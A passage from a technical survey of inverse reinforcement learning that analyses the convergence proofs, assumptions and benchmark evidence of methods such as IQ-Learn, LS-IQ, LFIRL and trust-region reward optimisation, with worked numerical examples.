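These results come from the practical version described in the section on lag, not the algorithm in the theorem. The practical version runs ten episodes of soft actor-critic per reward update. Half-Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, and Zeng and colleagues recorded the Half-Cheetah score after two million environment steps, so the reward had changed at most 200 times.

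At soft actor-critic's usual rate, the policy and critic received about 10,000 updates per reward step, with a step size 30 times the reward's. The experiments therefore separate the timescales mainly by running a long inner loop, so they resemble a nested method with a warm start more than a single loop. Zeng and colleagues did not vary the number of episodes per reward step, so the scores do not show how much inner training the reward needs.

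### One critic update per reward step

Zhang and colleagues, whose lengthening inner loops appeared in the section on early stopping, also propose a single-loop algorithm that does not need exact evaluation. Its critic is a two-layer network of width m:

Q(s, a; W) = (1/m) Σ_j b_j max(0, W_j · x)

Here x is a feature vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. Each b_j is a random sign that stays fixed, so training changes only the weights W_j. The reward network has the same form.

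At each iteration, the algorithm samples one transition from the current policy, computes its Bellman residual δ and changes W by −ηδ∇Q, where η is the critic's step size. If this moves W farther than B from its initial value, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest point within that distance. It then averages the result with all earlier weights and takes the softmax of the averaged network as the new policy. Next, it samples an expert trajectory and a learner trajectory and updates the reward with one step of size α. Because the target in δ contains the smoothed maximum, the critic is trained to estimate the optimal values for the current reward instead of the values of the current policy.

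This algorithm has two explicit step sizes, which Zhang and colleagues set to η = K^(−3/4) for long runs and α = α₀/K^σ. According to their theorem, the average policy error and the average squared reward gradient both fall as K^(−1/8) for a suitable σ, apart from an error due to the finite width of the networks. Reaching a tolerance of ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ iterations, or 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

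Under these bounds, the single loop and the version with lengthening inner loops both need on the order of ε⁻⁸ critic updates, but the second needs fewer reward steps, on the order of ε⁻⁴. Each reward step in either version requires new trajectories. The bounds are worst cases, so the single loop may still be faster in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that their algorithm finds the globally best reward. Their argument relies on very wide networks, whose individual weights barely move during training. Almost every unit then stays on the same side of zero for each input, so the output is a linear function of the weights with fixed random features, and the likelihood is concave, as it is for any linear reward. For a network of finite width m, they bound how far the likelihood can depart from concavity, and this bound shrinks as m^(−1/2).

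### A missing term for the moving reward

The proof of the single-loop rate has a gap in the March 2025 version of the paper. Let W* be the best critic weights for the current reward. A lemma bounds the critic's squared error at each iteration by the decrease in the squared distance between its weights and W*, divided by roughly η, plus a small term. If W* stayed fixed, these decreases would add up to at most the initial squared distance. But W* moves whenever the reward changes, and the proof omits the term needed to account for that movement.

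The proof replaces each fall in squared distance with the squared length of the critic's own step, citing the triangle inequality, which does not hold for squared distances. If the critic moves from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, the squared distance falls by 3, but the squared step is only 1. The replacement also implies, absurdly, that a critic that never learned anything would be accurate, because the resulting bound on the critic's error shrinks to zero, apart from the network error, as η shrinks to zero.

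The usual repair adds a term proportional to α/η, the ratio of the reward step to the critic step, provided that W* changes smoothly with the reward. This term vanishes only if the reward step shrinks faster than the critic step, which is the purpose of using two timescales. The stated theorem does not require this. It gives the same rate for any σ between 1/8 and 7/8, and the paper recommends 1/8 (printed as −1/8). For a million iterations with α₀ = 1, the reward step is then 0.18 and the critic step is 0.00003, so the reward has the larger step even though it is supposed to change more slowly. Choosing σ = 7/8 would put the step sizes in the right order, but the rate would still need a new proof. The theorem for lengthening inner loops does not use this argument.

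Averaging the critic's weights over the whole run causes another delay. An average reduces noise when the reward is fixed, but here it also includes weights learned for every earlier reward. In the running example, suppose the critic is exact at every iteration and the policy uses the average of all the critic's values so far. Near the solution, the deviation in θ then oscillates, and its amplitude shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of reward steps. At α = 0.05, a tenfold reduction takes about 2,800 steps, and the next takes 10,000 times as many. Averaging only recent weights would avoid this.

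### How far the assumptions cover practical networks

Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires much wider networks than practitioners use. The largest part of the network error falls as m^(−1/4), where m is the network width, so reducing it tenfold takes a network 10,000 times as wide. At the width of 64 used in their experiments, m^(−1/4) is 0.35, and it reaches 0.01 only at a width of 100 million.

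Even infinite width may not be enough with the formula as printed. Because of the factor 1/m, moving the weights by a distance B changes the output by at most B/√m. If the initial output is near zero, B must therefore be at least about 2.44√m to represent the value V(s1) = 2.44 in the running example. But the network error contains the terms B^(3/2) m^(−1/2) and B^(5/4) m^(−1/4), which grow with the width if B grows as √m. Parts of the appendix use a factor of 1/√m, for which a fixed B is enough, but other lemmas need 1/m.

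The bound on the number of demonstrations has the same problem. It falls as 1/m². For m = 10,000, γ = 0.99, a likelihood error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires 0.07 of a trajectory, but no method can learn a reward from less than one demonstration. The bound becomes this small because a wider network has smaller outputs, and therefore smaller likelihood differences to estimate.

The assumptions about data are also restrictive:

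- There can be only finitely many actions, whereas the robots in the experiments have continuous ones.
- The features must not concentrate near any plane through the origin. A single input that is always zero violates this condition.
- Transitions must come from the long-run distribution of the policy. In the original running example, the agent spends the long run in an absorbing state, so the critic would never see the decision at s0.

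The contraction assumption from the section on early stopping limits how much the smoothed maxima, V, can change when the critic's weights change. Averaged over the data, the squared change in V must be less than 1/γ² times the squared change in the Q-values, or 1.23 times at γ = 0.9. For small changes, this holds if the actions come from the critic's own softmax policy, because V then changes by the policy-weighted average of the changes in Q. It can fail badly with old data. Suppose the softmax policy chooses an action 90% of the time but the data contain it only 1% of the time. A small change δ in that action's Q-value changes V by about 0.9δ. The squared change in V is then about 0.81δ², while the squared change in Q averages 0.01δ² over the data, a ratio of about 81. Soft actor-critic trains on a replay buffer, where such mismatches can easily occur.

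The policy results in both neural theorems are also stronger than the critic lemma supports. The theorems bound the largest error over all states, but the lemma bounds only the mean squared error over the sampled states. A mean squared error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10 in one state out of 10,000.

The experiments do not test the single-loop theorem, because Zhang and colleagues again ran ten episodes of soft actor-critic before each reward step. They used networks with two hidden layers. The 2025 paper reports only imitation scores, which averaged 3,263 on Hopper, 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, 5,182 on Walker and 4,920 on Ant over three seeds. The Half-Cheetah score is well above the 4,087 and 4,473 from 2022, although the two papers describe nearly the same procedure. Longer training may explain this, because the 2022 scores come from fixed budgets of one or two million steps and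 the 2025 runs continued until they converged.

### Single-loop methods for other outer objectives

With an outer objective other than likelihood, the hypergradient normally contains an inverse Hessian. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid second derivatives in a single-loop algorithm. They build on a penalty method from general bilevel optimisation, which compares two policies. Let J be the inner objective and F the outer loss. One policy, π_θ, maximises J, while the other, π_w, maximises J − wF for a small weight w. The hypergradient is then approximately

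∂F/∂θ + (1/w) × [ ∂J/∂θ at π_θ − ∂J/∂θ at π_w ]

This works in the running example. Let F be the negative log-likelihood of the expert's choice, so the exact hypergradient at θ = 0 is −3.6. At θ = 0, π_θ goes 50% of the time, and with w = 0.01, π_w goes 50.4% of the time. Since ∂J/∂θ is nine times the probability of going, the formula gives −3.56 for w = 0.01 and −3.28 for w = 0.1.

A small w makes the formula more accurate but magnifies value errors. If the probability of going is wrong by 0.001 in only one of the two policies, the estimate at w = 0.01 changes by 0.9, a quarter of the correct value. Errors that affect both policies equally mostly cancel in the difference, but they still leave the usual bias in the reward. For likelihood objectives, the ordinary gradient formula needs only one policy and does not divide by w.

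Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues analyse a changing outer variable together with a policy and a value estimate that are still being learned. Their analysis includes the movement of the inner solution, which the neural single-loop proof omits. With a fixed entropy weight, they prove that their algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best rate they list for recent nested algorithms for entropy-regularised problems, which is ε⁻³ for Gaur and colleagues (2025), compared with ε⁻³·⁵ for Yang and colleagues (2025) and ε⁻⁴ for Thoma and colleagues (2024). These results are for bilevel reinforcement learning in general, which includes inverse reinforcement learning as one application.

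| Algorithm | Setting for the values | Order of the bound | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL | Exact evaluation | ε⁻² iterations | 4 times |
| Bilevel actor-critic, fixed entropy weight | Learned, finite states and actions | ε⁻³ samples | 8 times |
| Neural single loop (proof incomplete) | Learned, very wide networks | ε⁻⁸ iterations | 256 times |
| Bilevel actor-critic, shrinking entropy weight | Learned, finite states and actions | ε⁻¹⁰ samples | 1,024 times |

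The bounds are in different units, since an ML-IRL iteration includes a complete policy evaluation. The actor-critic result uses step sizes that do not depend on a target accuracy chosen in advance, so a longer run keeps improving its guarantee. The table does not show this advantage.

The last row of the table is for outer objectives that depend on a policy with no entropy bonus. The algorithm gradually reduces the entropy weight, and the policy approaches the most random of the optimal policies. This requires separate rates for five quantities: the entropy weight, the penalty, the outer variable, the policy and the values. Reducing the entropy weight to zero is wrong for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the weight is part of the model of the expert. In the running example, an entropy weight of τ gives log-odds of 9θ/τ, so the fitted reward is 0.244τ, which shrinks to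 zero with τ. The guarantee for a fixed weight is therefore the relevant one.

Both guarantees from Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues assume that every state has some minimum probability of being the starting state and that the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy. Large robot and language tasks rarely satisfy these conditions. Across their experiments, they found that keeping the entropy weight fixed generally gave a worse solution to the original problem, which has no entropy term. They also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to fine-tune a small language model to write happy tweets, and report a substantially better solution than comparable baselines. This suggests that the algorithm can be useful beyond small tabular problems. But the experiment uses human feedback instead of expert demonstrations, so it does not test whether the method recovers an accurate reward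 from an expert's behaviour.

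## Learning the value function directly in place of the reward

The methods so far store the reward and the value function separately, and errors arise when the two are inconsistent. Another family of methods trains only a Q-function and computes the reward from it.

### One reward for every Q-function

The value function can be learned directly in place of the reward because a critic with Bellman residual b is exactly optimal for the reward r + b (see the section on value errors). In the running example, the critic that led the outer loop to θ = 0.144 therefore contained the correct reward of 0.244.

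Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, build a method on this relationship. The implicit reward of a Q-function is

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Each Q-function has one implicit reward, r_Q, and each reward has one Q-function, because the soft Bellman equations have exactly one solution. A search over Q-functions can therefore replace a search over rewards that runs an inner loop for each reward. The new search needs no inner loop because the optimal policy for r_Q is the softmax of Q.

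Substituting r_Q into the likelihood from the first section gives

L = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) ) ] − E[ V(s_0) ]

The next-state values cancel along the expert's trajectory, leaving the discounted sum of Q − V, where Q − V is the log-probability of the expert's action. Maximising the likelihood with an unrestricted Q-function therefore just imitates the expert. In the running example, it sets Q(go) − Q(stop) to ln 9 but does not determine the value of s1. If stopping is worth 0 and s1 is worth 50, the implicit reward is 5 per step in s1 and −42.8 for the choice to go. The nested method avoided this ambiguity by fixing every reward except θ at zero.

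### The role of the regulariser

IQ-Learn settles the ambiguity with a penalty on the implicit reward. Its objective is

J(Q) = E_E[ φ( Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s_0) ]

Here E_E is the average under the expert's occupancy measure and φ is a concave function. The most common choice is φ(x) = x − cx², which penalises large squared rewards. Without the penalty, the environment's dynamics would have no effect on the objective. With it, each choice of φ corresponds to a different statistical distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. The squared penalty gives the χ² divergence, and its solution satisfies

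r_Q = (1/2c) × (1 − d_π/d_E)

where d_π and d_E are the learner's and the expert's occupancies of a state-action pair. If the learner matched the expert exactly, the reward would be zero everywhere, and an agent with zero reward would not behave like the expert. The solution is therefore a compromise. In the running example with c = 0.5, the learner goes 88.2% of the time. The reward is 0.020 at every step after a decision to go, including the decision itself, and −0.181 at every step after a decision to stop. With c = 5 the learner goes 78% of the time, and with c = 0.05 it goes 89.8% of the time.

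Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q when φ never decreases, so a table of Q-values has a single best solution. The squared penalty breaks that condition for rewards above 1/(2c). They show that a unique solution still exists, although the objective is less well behaved for those rewards. For a neural network, J is not generally concave in the weights, but it is still a fixed function that each small step can improve, unlike the reward update in the three-action example.

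In practice, the method departs from this theory in two ways. First, the sum in V is intractable with continuous actions, so a separate policy network approximates the softmax and the method again alternates between two updates. Second, target networks helped on simulated robots, but when a delayed copy of the network supplies the next-state value, the update is no longer the gradient of J. On simple tasks with discrete actions, Garg and colleagues found that target networks only slowed training.

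### How a Q error becomes a reward error

In a nested method, a value error reaches the reward through the policy's behaviour. When the value function is learned directly, the error enters through subtraction, because the implicit reward is the Q-value minus the discounted next value. If no Q-value is off by more than ε, the implicit reward is off by at most (1 + γ)ε. This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the error can still be large compared with the reward. At γ = 0.99, a state that gives a reward of r at every step forever has a value of 100r. If Q is 1% too high and the next value is 1% too low, the implicit reward is 2.99r, almost three times the correct reward.

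Some of these errors do not affect behaviour in the original environment. Suppose the value of s1 is too high by 1.0 while the Q-values at s0 are correct. The reward in s1 rises by 0.1 per step, and the reward for going falls by 0.9. The discounted total does not change, so the agent still goes 90% of the time. If the environment changes so that half of all attempts fail, the predicted rate of going under this reward is 66% instead of the correct 75%. The nested method made the same mistake with an overestimate of 1.0.

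The data contain only one sampled next state per transition, so random transitions add sampling variance to the squared penalty, as they do to a squared Bellman residual. When half of the attempts to reach s1 fail, this variance is 1.21. With c = 0.5, it adds 0.60 to the penalty for each decision to go, even though the reward is correct. The learner can reduce this addition by moving the values of s1 and the zero-reward state closer together, which makes the reward too small.

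Old data cause less trouble in the other term of the objective, the starting value. For any policy, the discounted sum of V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) along a trajectory equals V(s_0), so replay-buffer transitions can estimate the starting value without a correction for which policy produced them. In a nested method, however, old episodes in the learner's term moved θ from 0.244 to 0.315. Garg and colleagues found that an equal mix of learner and expert data worked best, and that estimating the starting value this way kept the network from overfitting to the starting states. The identity requires discount weights. Without them, sampling every time step equally from the buffer amounts to treating each visited state as a possible starting state.

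How the reward is read out matters most for transfer. Garg and colleagues compute it for a single transition as

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

With this formula as the reward, the old Q-function still solves the soft Bellman equations in an environment with different transition probabilities, because the −γV(s′) in the reward cancels the γV(s′) in the equation. The new agent therefore behaves exactly as the old one did. In the running example with failing attempts, a failure that lands the agent in the zero-reward state earns 2.20, which exactly offsets the lost future value, so the agent goes 90% of the time instead of 75%. Averaging over next states under the original dynamics before transferring the reward avoids this particular cancellation. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and suggest fitting a separate reward model to the trained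 Q-function.

### Fixed rewards in SQIL

*SQIL* (2019) is a simpler related method that learns no reward. It gives every transition from the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every transition from the learner 0, then runs an ordinary soft Q-learning or actor-critic algorithm. According to the paper, this amounts to imitation with a regulariser that favours sparse rewards, and it performed competitively with the adversarial method GAIL on image-based and low-dimensional tasks.

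The constant labels do not define a usable reward function, because the same transition gets a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whose data it came from. If each batch is half expert and half learner data, the average reward of a state-action pair is d_E/(d_E + d_π). In the running example, training settles where the learner goes 83% of the time, with average rewards of 0.52 for going and 0.37 for stopping. If the learner matched the expert, both averages would be 0.5 and the rewards would not favour going. Garg and colleagues add that the solution shifts with the random sampling, which can make training unstable near convergence.

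### Bounded rewards in LS-IQ

IQ-Learn's penalty has a weakness where the expert rarely goes. In the formula above, the ratio d_π/d_E has no upper limit, so the reward has no lower limit. Garg and colleagues already penalised rewards on the learner's states as well in their experiments with continuous control, but their theory did not cover this change. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, supply the analysis. If the penalty is averaged equally over expert and learner data, the best reward is

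r = (1/c) × (d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The following table gives the best reward for the zero-reward state in the running example, against a learner that goes half the time, with c = 0.5.

| How often the expert stops | Penalty on expert data only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | −1.33 |
| 1% | −49 | −1.92 |
| 0.1% | −499 | −1.99 |
| Never | no lower limit | −2 |

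Al-Hafez and colleagues also prove that, apart from an entropy term, the new objective is equivalent to a least-squares problem: fitting the Q-function so that the implicit reward is as close as possible to 1/c on expert data and −1/c on learner data. This is SQIL with different constants. The equivalence also makes target networks easier to justify, because the problem resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed rewards.

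Known reward limits make three further changes possible:

- **Clipped targets.** The correct values, without entropy, lie between −1/(c(1 − γ)) and 1/(c(1 − γ)), so LS-IQ clips the target network's output to that range. Inverse reinforcement learning normally lacks such a range, as the section on divergence explained. Al-Hafez and colleagues report that IQ-Learn's targets often left it.
- **Absorbing states.** IQ-Learn assumes that a terminal state is worth zero. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a learner that falls over is then charged −2 once, whereas one that keeps moving outside the expert's states can accumulate −200. LS-IQ charges −200 for the fall as well. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* found the same closed-form value unstable, but its reward came from a changing classifier, while LS-IQ's is constant.
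- **Fixed expert targets.** On expert data, LS-IQ replaces the bootstrapped target with the largest possible value, 1/(c(1 − γ)). Expert transitions then no longer pass on errors from the next state's value.

The last change introduces a bias, because it assigns the highest possible value to everything the expert does, including its occasional stops. In the running example with c = 0.5, the change makes the learner go 85% of the time instead of 88%. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify the change only intuitively and leave its bias to future work, but the change significantly improved performance in their ablations. Two extra critics, which separate entropy from reward and correct the policy update for the new penalty, had little effect.

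On a small navigation task in which entering a forbidden area ended the episode, an agent using LS-IQ's treatment of absorbing states reached the goal consistently, while one using IQ-Learn's did not. On six simulated robots with 1 to 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ matched or beat IQ-Learn, SQIL and two adversarial methods. These experiments measured imitation, so they do not show that LS-IQ's bounded reward is closer to the true reward.

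### Conflicting evidence about IQ-Learn

Published scores for IQ-Learn differ considerably. Garg and colleagues reported near-expert performance from one demonstration, while Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn's training unstable and obtained lower scores on the three tasks below. Each percentage is relative to the expert used in that paper.

| Task | Garg and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
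| Hopper | 3,546 (100%) | 2,981 (83%) |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,077 (100%) | 4,176 (82%) |
| Walker | 5,134 (97%) | 3,961 (74%) |

On two other tasks, Ant and Humanoid, Zeng and colleagues could not match the original results, so their comparison used the published scores. They were promoting their own method, ML-IRL, and had less reason to tune IQ-Learn. But Al-Hafez and colleagues, who also had a competing method, saw poor results on Hopper and Walker from one of IQ-Learn's two variants, even after checking that their implementations performed comparably to the originals. They argue that the other variant, which estimates the learner's return from the values of all visited states, should suffer less because it penalises early termination more strongly. These results suggest that IQ-Learn can imitate very well, but that its success depends on implementation choices.

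Evidence about the learned reward is even more mixed. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn's rewards had correlations with the true reward of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. On Hopper, GAIL reached 0.90 and SQIL 0.72. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn produced rewards that closely resembled those from classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in less than a third of the time. But the Hopper correlation compares total rewards over whole episodes. Shifting reward between steps, as in the example with +0.1 and −0.9, hardly changes these totals, so the comparison cannot detect the errors that matter most under new dynamics.

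Zeng and colleagues tested transfer to new dynamics directly, using the robot with two disabled legs. IQ-Learn's frozen reward scored −1, while their own method's scored 188. When they trained IQ-Learn on the disabled robot, it scored −12. They attribute the failure partly to a Q-function that does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. However, with exact expectations and an exact softmax, every Q-function satisfies that equation for its own implicit reward. Their other explanation, dependence on the old dynamics, is more convincing, and IQ-Learn's creators acknowledge this limitation. The transfer result therefore deserves more weight than the differences in imitation scores, even though it comes from a competitor.

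### Recovering values in sequence

IQ-Learn removes the inner loop, but each update still changes the policy and the reward together. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train each component once and freeze it before starting the next. Their method, LFIRL, first trains a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise, on the demonstrations alone. In training, the network also learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change to an action makes the expert more likely to take it.

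The score is useful because log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V does not depend on the action. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action is therefore the gradient of Q. LFIRL uses it in three stages, given here for an entropy weight of 1 and a uniform reference policy:

1. **Q and V.** A Q-network learns to match the score at expert actions with noise added. A second loss term requires expert actions to have higher values than nearby actions by a small margin. A value network then fits V, the logarithm of the average of exp Q over actions from the reference policy, by minimising exp(Q − V) − (Q − V) − 1.
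2. **Offset.** The score determines how Q varies across actions but not its level in each state. A third network b(s) supplies the level. It minimises the squared implicit reward on recorded transitions, and it pushes the value of absorbing states to zero. LFIRL then refits V to the corrected Q.
3. **Reward.** A reward network learns to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′), after clipping and rescaling. Since this is a regression, it averages over the sampled next states and so avoids the variance error described above. The squared reward in the second stage is still subject to it.

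This sequence cannot oscillate because later stages do not affect earlier ones, but this also means that later stages cannot correct an error in Q.

The supporting theorem shows that Q is correct up to an offset for each state if the expert is exactly soft-optimal, the score is exact and Q matches it perfectly. In practice, a denoiser at a given noise level learns the score of the expert's actions blurred by that noise. If the expert's actions have a narrow bell-shaped spread, noise of the same size roughly halves the gradient, which makes the expert's preferences look half as strong. It is also hard to learn how often the expert chooses each of several separate clusters of actions. If an expert steers left 90% of the time and right 10%, the scores close to each cluster are almost the same as for an even split. The scores that would reveal the ratio are between the clusters, where there are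 few or no demonstrations.

IQ-Learn fixes this same free offset with its penalty, while LFIRL fixes it by assuming that absorbing states have zero reward and that other rewards are small. The running example violates the first assumption. Forcing V(s1) to zero assigns the whole advantage of 2.20 to the decision to go, and the reward then predicts that the agent still goes 90% of the time when half of its attempts fail.

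Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight other methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand holding a pen and a block-pushing task. The table gives average correlations between learned and true rewards on individual state-action pairs, and the range of training times over the six tasks.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.4–1.9 h |
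| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 9.5–18.5 h |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.9–14.9 h |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 2.1–6.8 h |

LFIRL had the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six tasks. It was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task, including the time to train the diffusion policy. Removing the offset or reducing the number of demonstrations made the results consistently worse. A version that replaced the diffusion policy with flow matching, another kind of generative model, recovered weaker rewards after the same number of training epochs.

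The speed advantage is easier to accept than the ranking of the rewards. Harmless reward shaping can lower a correlation over individual pairs, so this measure can understate the quality of an IQ-Learn reward. A correlation over episode totals can overstate it. Chen and colleagues also trained new agents on the recovered rewards in the mazes and the kitchen, where LFIRL was usually best or close to it. This is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the rewards transfer to new dynamics, because the agents were trained in the original environments.

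### What identifies the reward

All of these methods need an extra assumption to choose one reward, because behaviour alone determines only log π. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe the full set of rewards consistent with a policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

for any function v of the state, which is then the soft value function for that reward. The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the log-probability itself the reward. This pseudo-reward already answers some questions. In the running example it pays −0.105 for going, −2.303 for stopping and nothing afterwards. Always going is then worth 2.20 more than always stopping, which is also the correct difference under θ = 0.244. The agreement is general: in the original environment, every reward in the set gives the same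 difference in value between two policies. Predictions for a changed environment require the right v.

Economists usually choose v by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. This removes both loops, as the variant with repeated decisions illustrates. Since Q(leave) = 0 and the expert leaves 10% of the time, V(s1) = −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The reward for staying is then ln 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.125, the same as with the nested method. In larger problems, V follows from a linear Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the reference action. van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy.

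The calculation is sensitive to errors in the estimated policy. If the estimated probability of staying is 0.85 instead of 0.90, the reward comes out as 0.027. The same error in the reference policy of the conditional choice probability method gave 0.136, because it had only a second-order effect there. Van der Laan and colleagues add correction terms that remove the first-order effect of errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities on quantities such as the value of a new policy. Their estimators then have valid confidence intervals even if the policy and transition probabilities are estimated with flexible machine-learning models. The theory requires a finite set of actions, a known discount factor, a minimum probability for every action and sufficiently accurate first-stage estimates. A near-deterministic expert violates or nearly violates the minimum-probability condition.

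*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats the machine-learning and econometric versions of the problem together, as the minimisation of an average loss over recorded data. A simple loss of this kind combines imitation with a Bellman residual for the reference action a₀, whose reward r₀ is known:

−average log π_Q(a|s) + average over transitions with a₀ of ( Q(s, a₀) − r₀(s) − γV(s′) )²

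In the variant, the imitation term sets the difference between the two Q-values to ln 9 and the residual sets Q(leave) to zero, which again gives 0.125. When transitions are random, the squared residual includes the same spurious variance as IQ-Learn's penalty. Training a second network to predict V(s′) makes it possible to subtract this variance, because γ² times the network's average squared error estimates it. This reintroduces an inner problem, but the problem is regression rather than reinforcement learning.

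If the assumption about the reference action is wrong, no loss function will reveal the mistake, and neither will more demonstrations from the same environment. For example, if the reward for leaving is actually 1 instead of 0, the correct reward for staying is 0.225, but the fitted reward would still be 0.125.

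## Limiting how far the reward moves at each step

A separately stored reward is easier to carry over to new conditions than one computed from a Q-function, but it has to stay consistent with a policy that is also changing. Two recent methods limit the size of each change to maintain this consistency. Chen and colleagues limit how far the reward can move before the inner loop runs again. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* limits how far the policy can move, then computes the reward for which that policy is optimal.

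### A lower bound on the likelihood

Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), the theoretical method of Chen and colleagues, starts from the likelihood as the expert's return minus the best soft value:

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − max_π J(π, r_θ)

Here J(π, r) is the discounted reward plus entropy that policy π collects under reward r. To avoid a new maximisation for every θ, TRRO uses the value of the policy that the inner loop has already found for the current parameters θ_old:

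L_old(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − J(π_old, r_θ)

No policy beats the best one, so this surrogate is never below the true log-likelihood. The two are equal at θ_old and, by the envelope theorem, have the same slope there. Farther away, the surrogate overestimates it. In the running example with θ_old = 0, the old policy goes half the time and the surrogate is the straight line 3.6θ − 0.693. At θ = 1 the surrogate has risen to 2.91, which is impossible because this log-likelihood cannot be positive. The true value has fallen from −0.693 to −0.900.

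TRRO therefore subtracts a penalty. Let ε be the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. For a finite number of actions |A| and rewards between −R and R, Chen and colleagues prove that

L(θ_new) ≥ L_old(θ_new) − Cε

C = 2|A|/(1 − γ)² + [ (5 − γ)|A|R + (2 + γ − γ²)|A| log|A| ] / (1 − γ)⁴

The right-hand side of the inequality is a lower bound on the likelihood. At θ_old, ε is zero and the bound equals the likelihood. If θ_new maximises the bound, then the bound at θ_new is at least L(θ_old). The likelihood at θ_new is at least as high as the bound there, so the likelihood cannot fall. This argument requires π_old to be exactly optimal for θ_old, since otherwise the bound and the likelihood differ at θ_old.

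### A penalty that stops all movement

For 4 actions, a reward bound of 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term of C is 80,000 and the second is 27.2/0.01⁴, so C is about 2.7 billion. Changing a single reward by one millionth would add a penalty of about 2,700 units of log-likelihood.

The surrogate can never gain enough to offset this. Its gain is the difference between two discounted sums of reward changes, so it is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. C exceeds 2/(1 − γ) in every problem, because its first term alone does. Maximising the bound exactly therefore always returns the old reward, and the likelihood never falls because the reward never moves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may have a local maximum at θ_old, which they say would require a wider search, but this maximum is global.

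On CartPole with γ = 0.9, the theoretical constant C is 111,374. Training with this constant gave a final score of 19.1, compared with 313.6 for an adaptive coefficient kept between 0.001 and 10. There was reportedly some improvement during training even with the theoretical constant. Exact maximisation would have left the reward unchanged, so any progress must have come from approximations in the optimiser.

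The problem is the shape of the penalty as well as its size. The penalty grows in proportion to ε, whereas the surrogate's excess over the true likelihood grows only with ε². A reward change of ε moves the optimal Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ), so by the earlier bound it moves the occupancy measure by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)²). The excess is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times that distance:

L_old(θ_new) − L(θ_new) ≤ ε²/(1 − γ)³

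A quadratic penalty of this size would keep the guarantee and still let the reward move, because the gain from a small enough change exceeds the penalty.

In the running example, the excess is at most 10.1 times the squared change in θ. Maximising the surrogate minus this penalty moves θ from 0 to 0.178, almost the same as the first gradient step of 0.18 in the first section. Chen and colleagues argue that gradient steps with heuristic sizes, such as ML-IRL's decaying ones, cannot guarantee improvement at each step, but a small enough gradient step does when the likelihood's curvature has a known limit. In the example, any α below 0.099 is small enough if the inner loop is exact.

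### What the practical algorithm keeps

Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) is the practical version. It replaces Cε with μ times the square root of the summed squared reward changes over a batch of expert and learner transitions. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the policy for k rounds of soft actor-critic under the current reward, starting from the previous policy.
2. Freeze the policy and take n gradient steps on the surrogate minus the penalty, with new expert and learner samples for each step.
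3. Adjust μ for the next round. With the published settings, μ grows by a factor of 1.5 if the reward change exceeded 0.75 and shrinks by the same factor if the change was below 0.33.

The target change is 0.5 for the whole batch. If the batch has 512 transitions, this is an average change of about 0.02 per transition, so a larger batch makes the same target stricter.

Only the equality of slopes still holds from the guarantee, and only when the policy is optimal. In that case, a small enough step increases the likelihood, but the adaptive μ is not guaranteed to make the step small enough. The robots in the experiments also have continuous actions, for which C is infinite.

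Limiting the reward's movement does not correct a biased critic. With the constant overestimate of 1.0, θ in the running example still drifts from its correct value to 0.144, and a tighter limit only slows the drift.

The published settings raise another doubt because they list k = 1 and n = 1 for all nine benchmark tasks. A single reward step starts at θ_old, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero. As the algorithm is written, the penalty then has no effect at any value of μ, and PIRO reduces to the plain alternation of policy and reward updates that ML-IRL also uses. The sensitivity tests fit this, since changing the penalty's settings made little difference to the scores. A benchmark run with the penalty switched off would have settled the question, but Chen and colleagues report none.

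### PIRO's benchmark results

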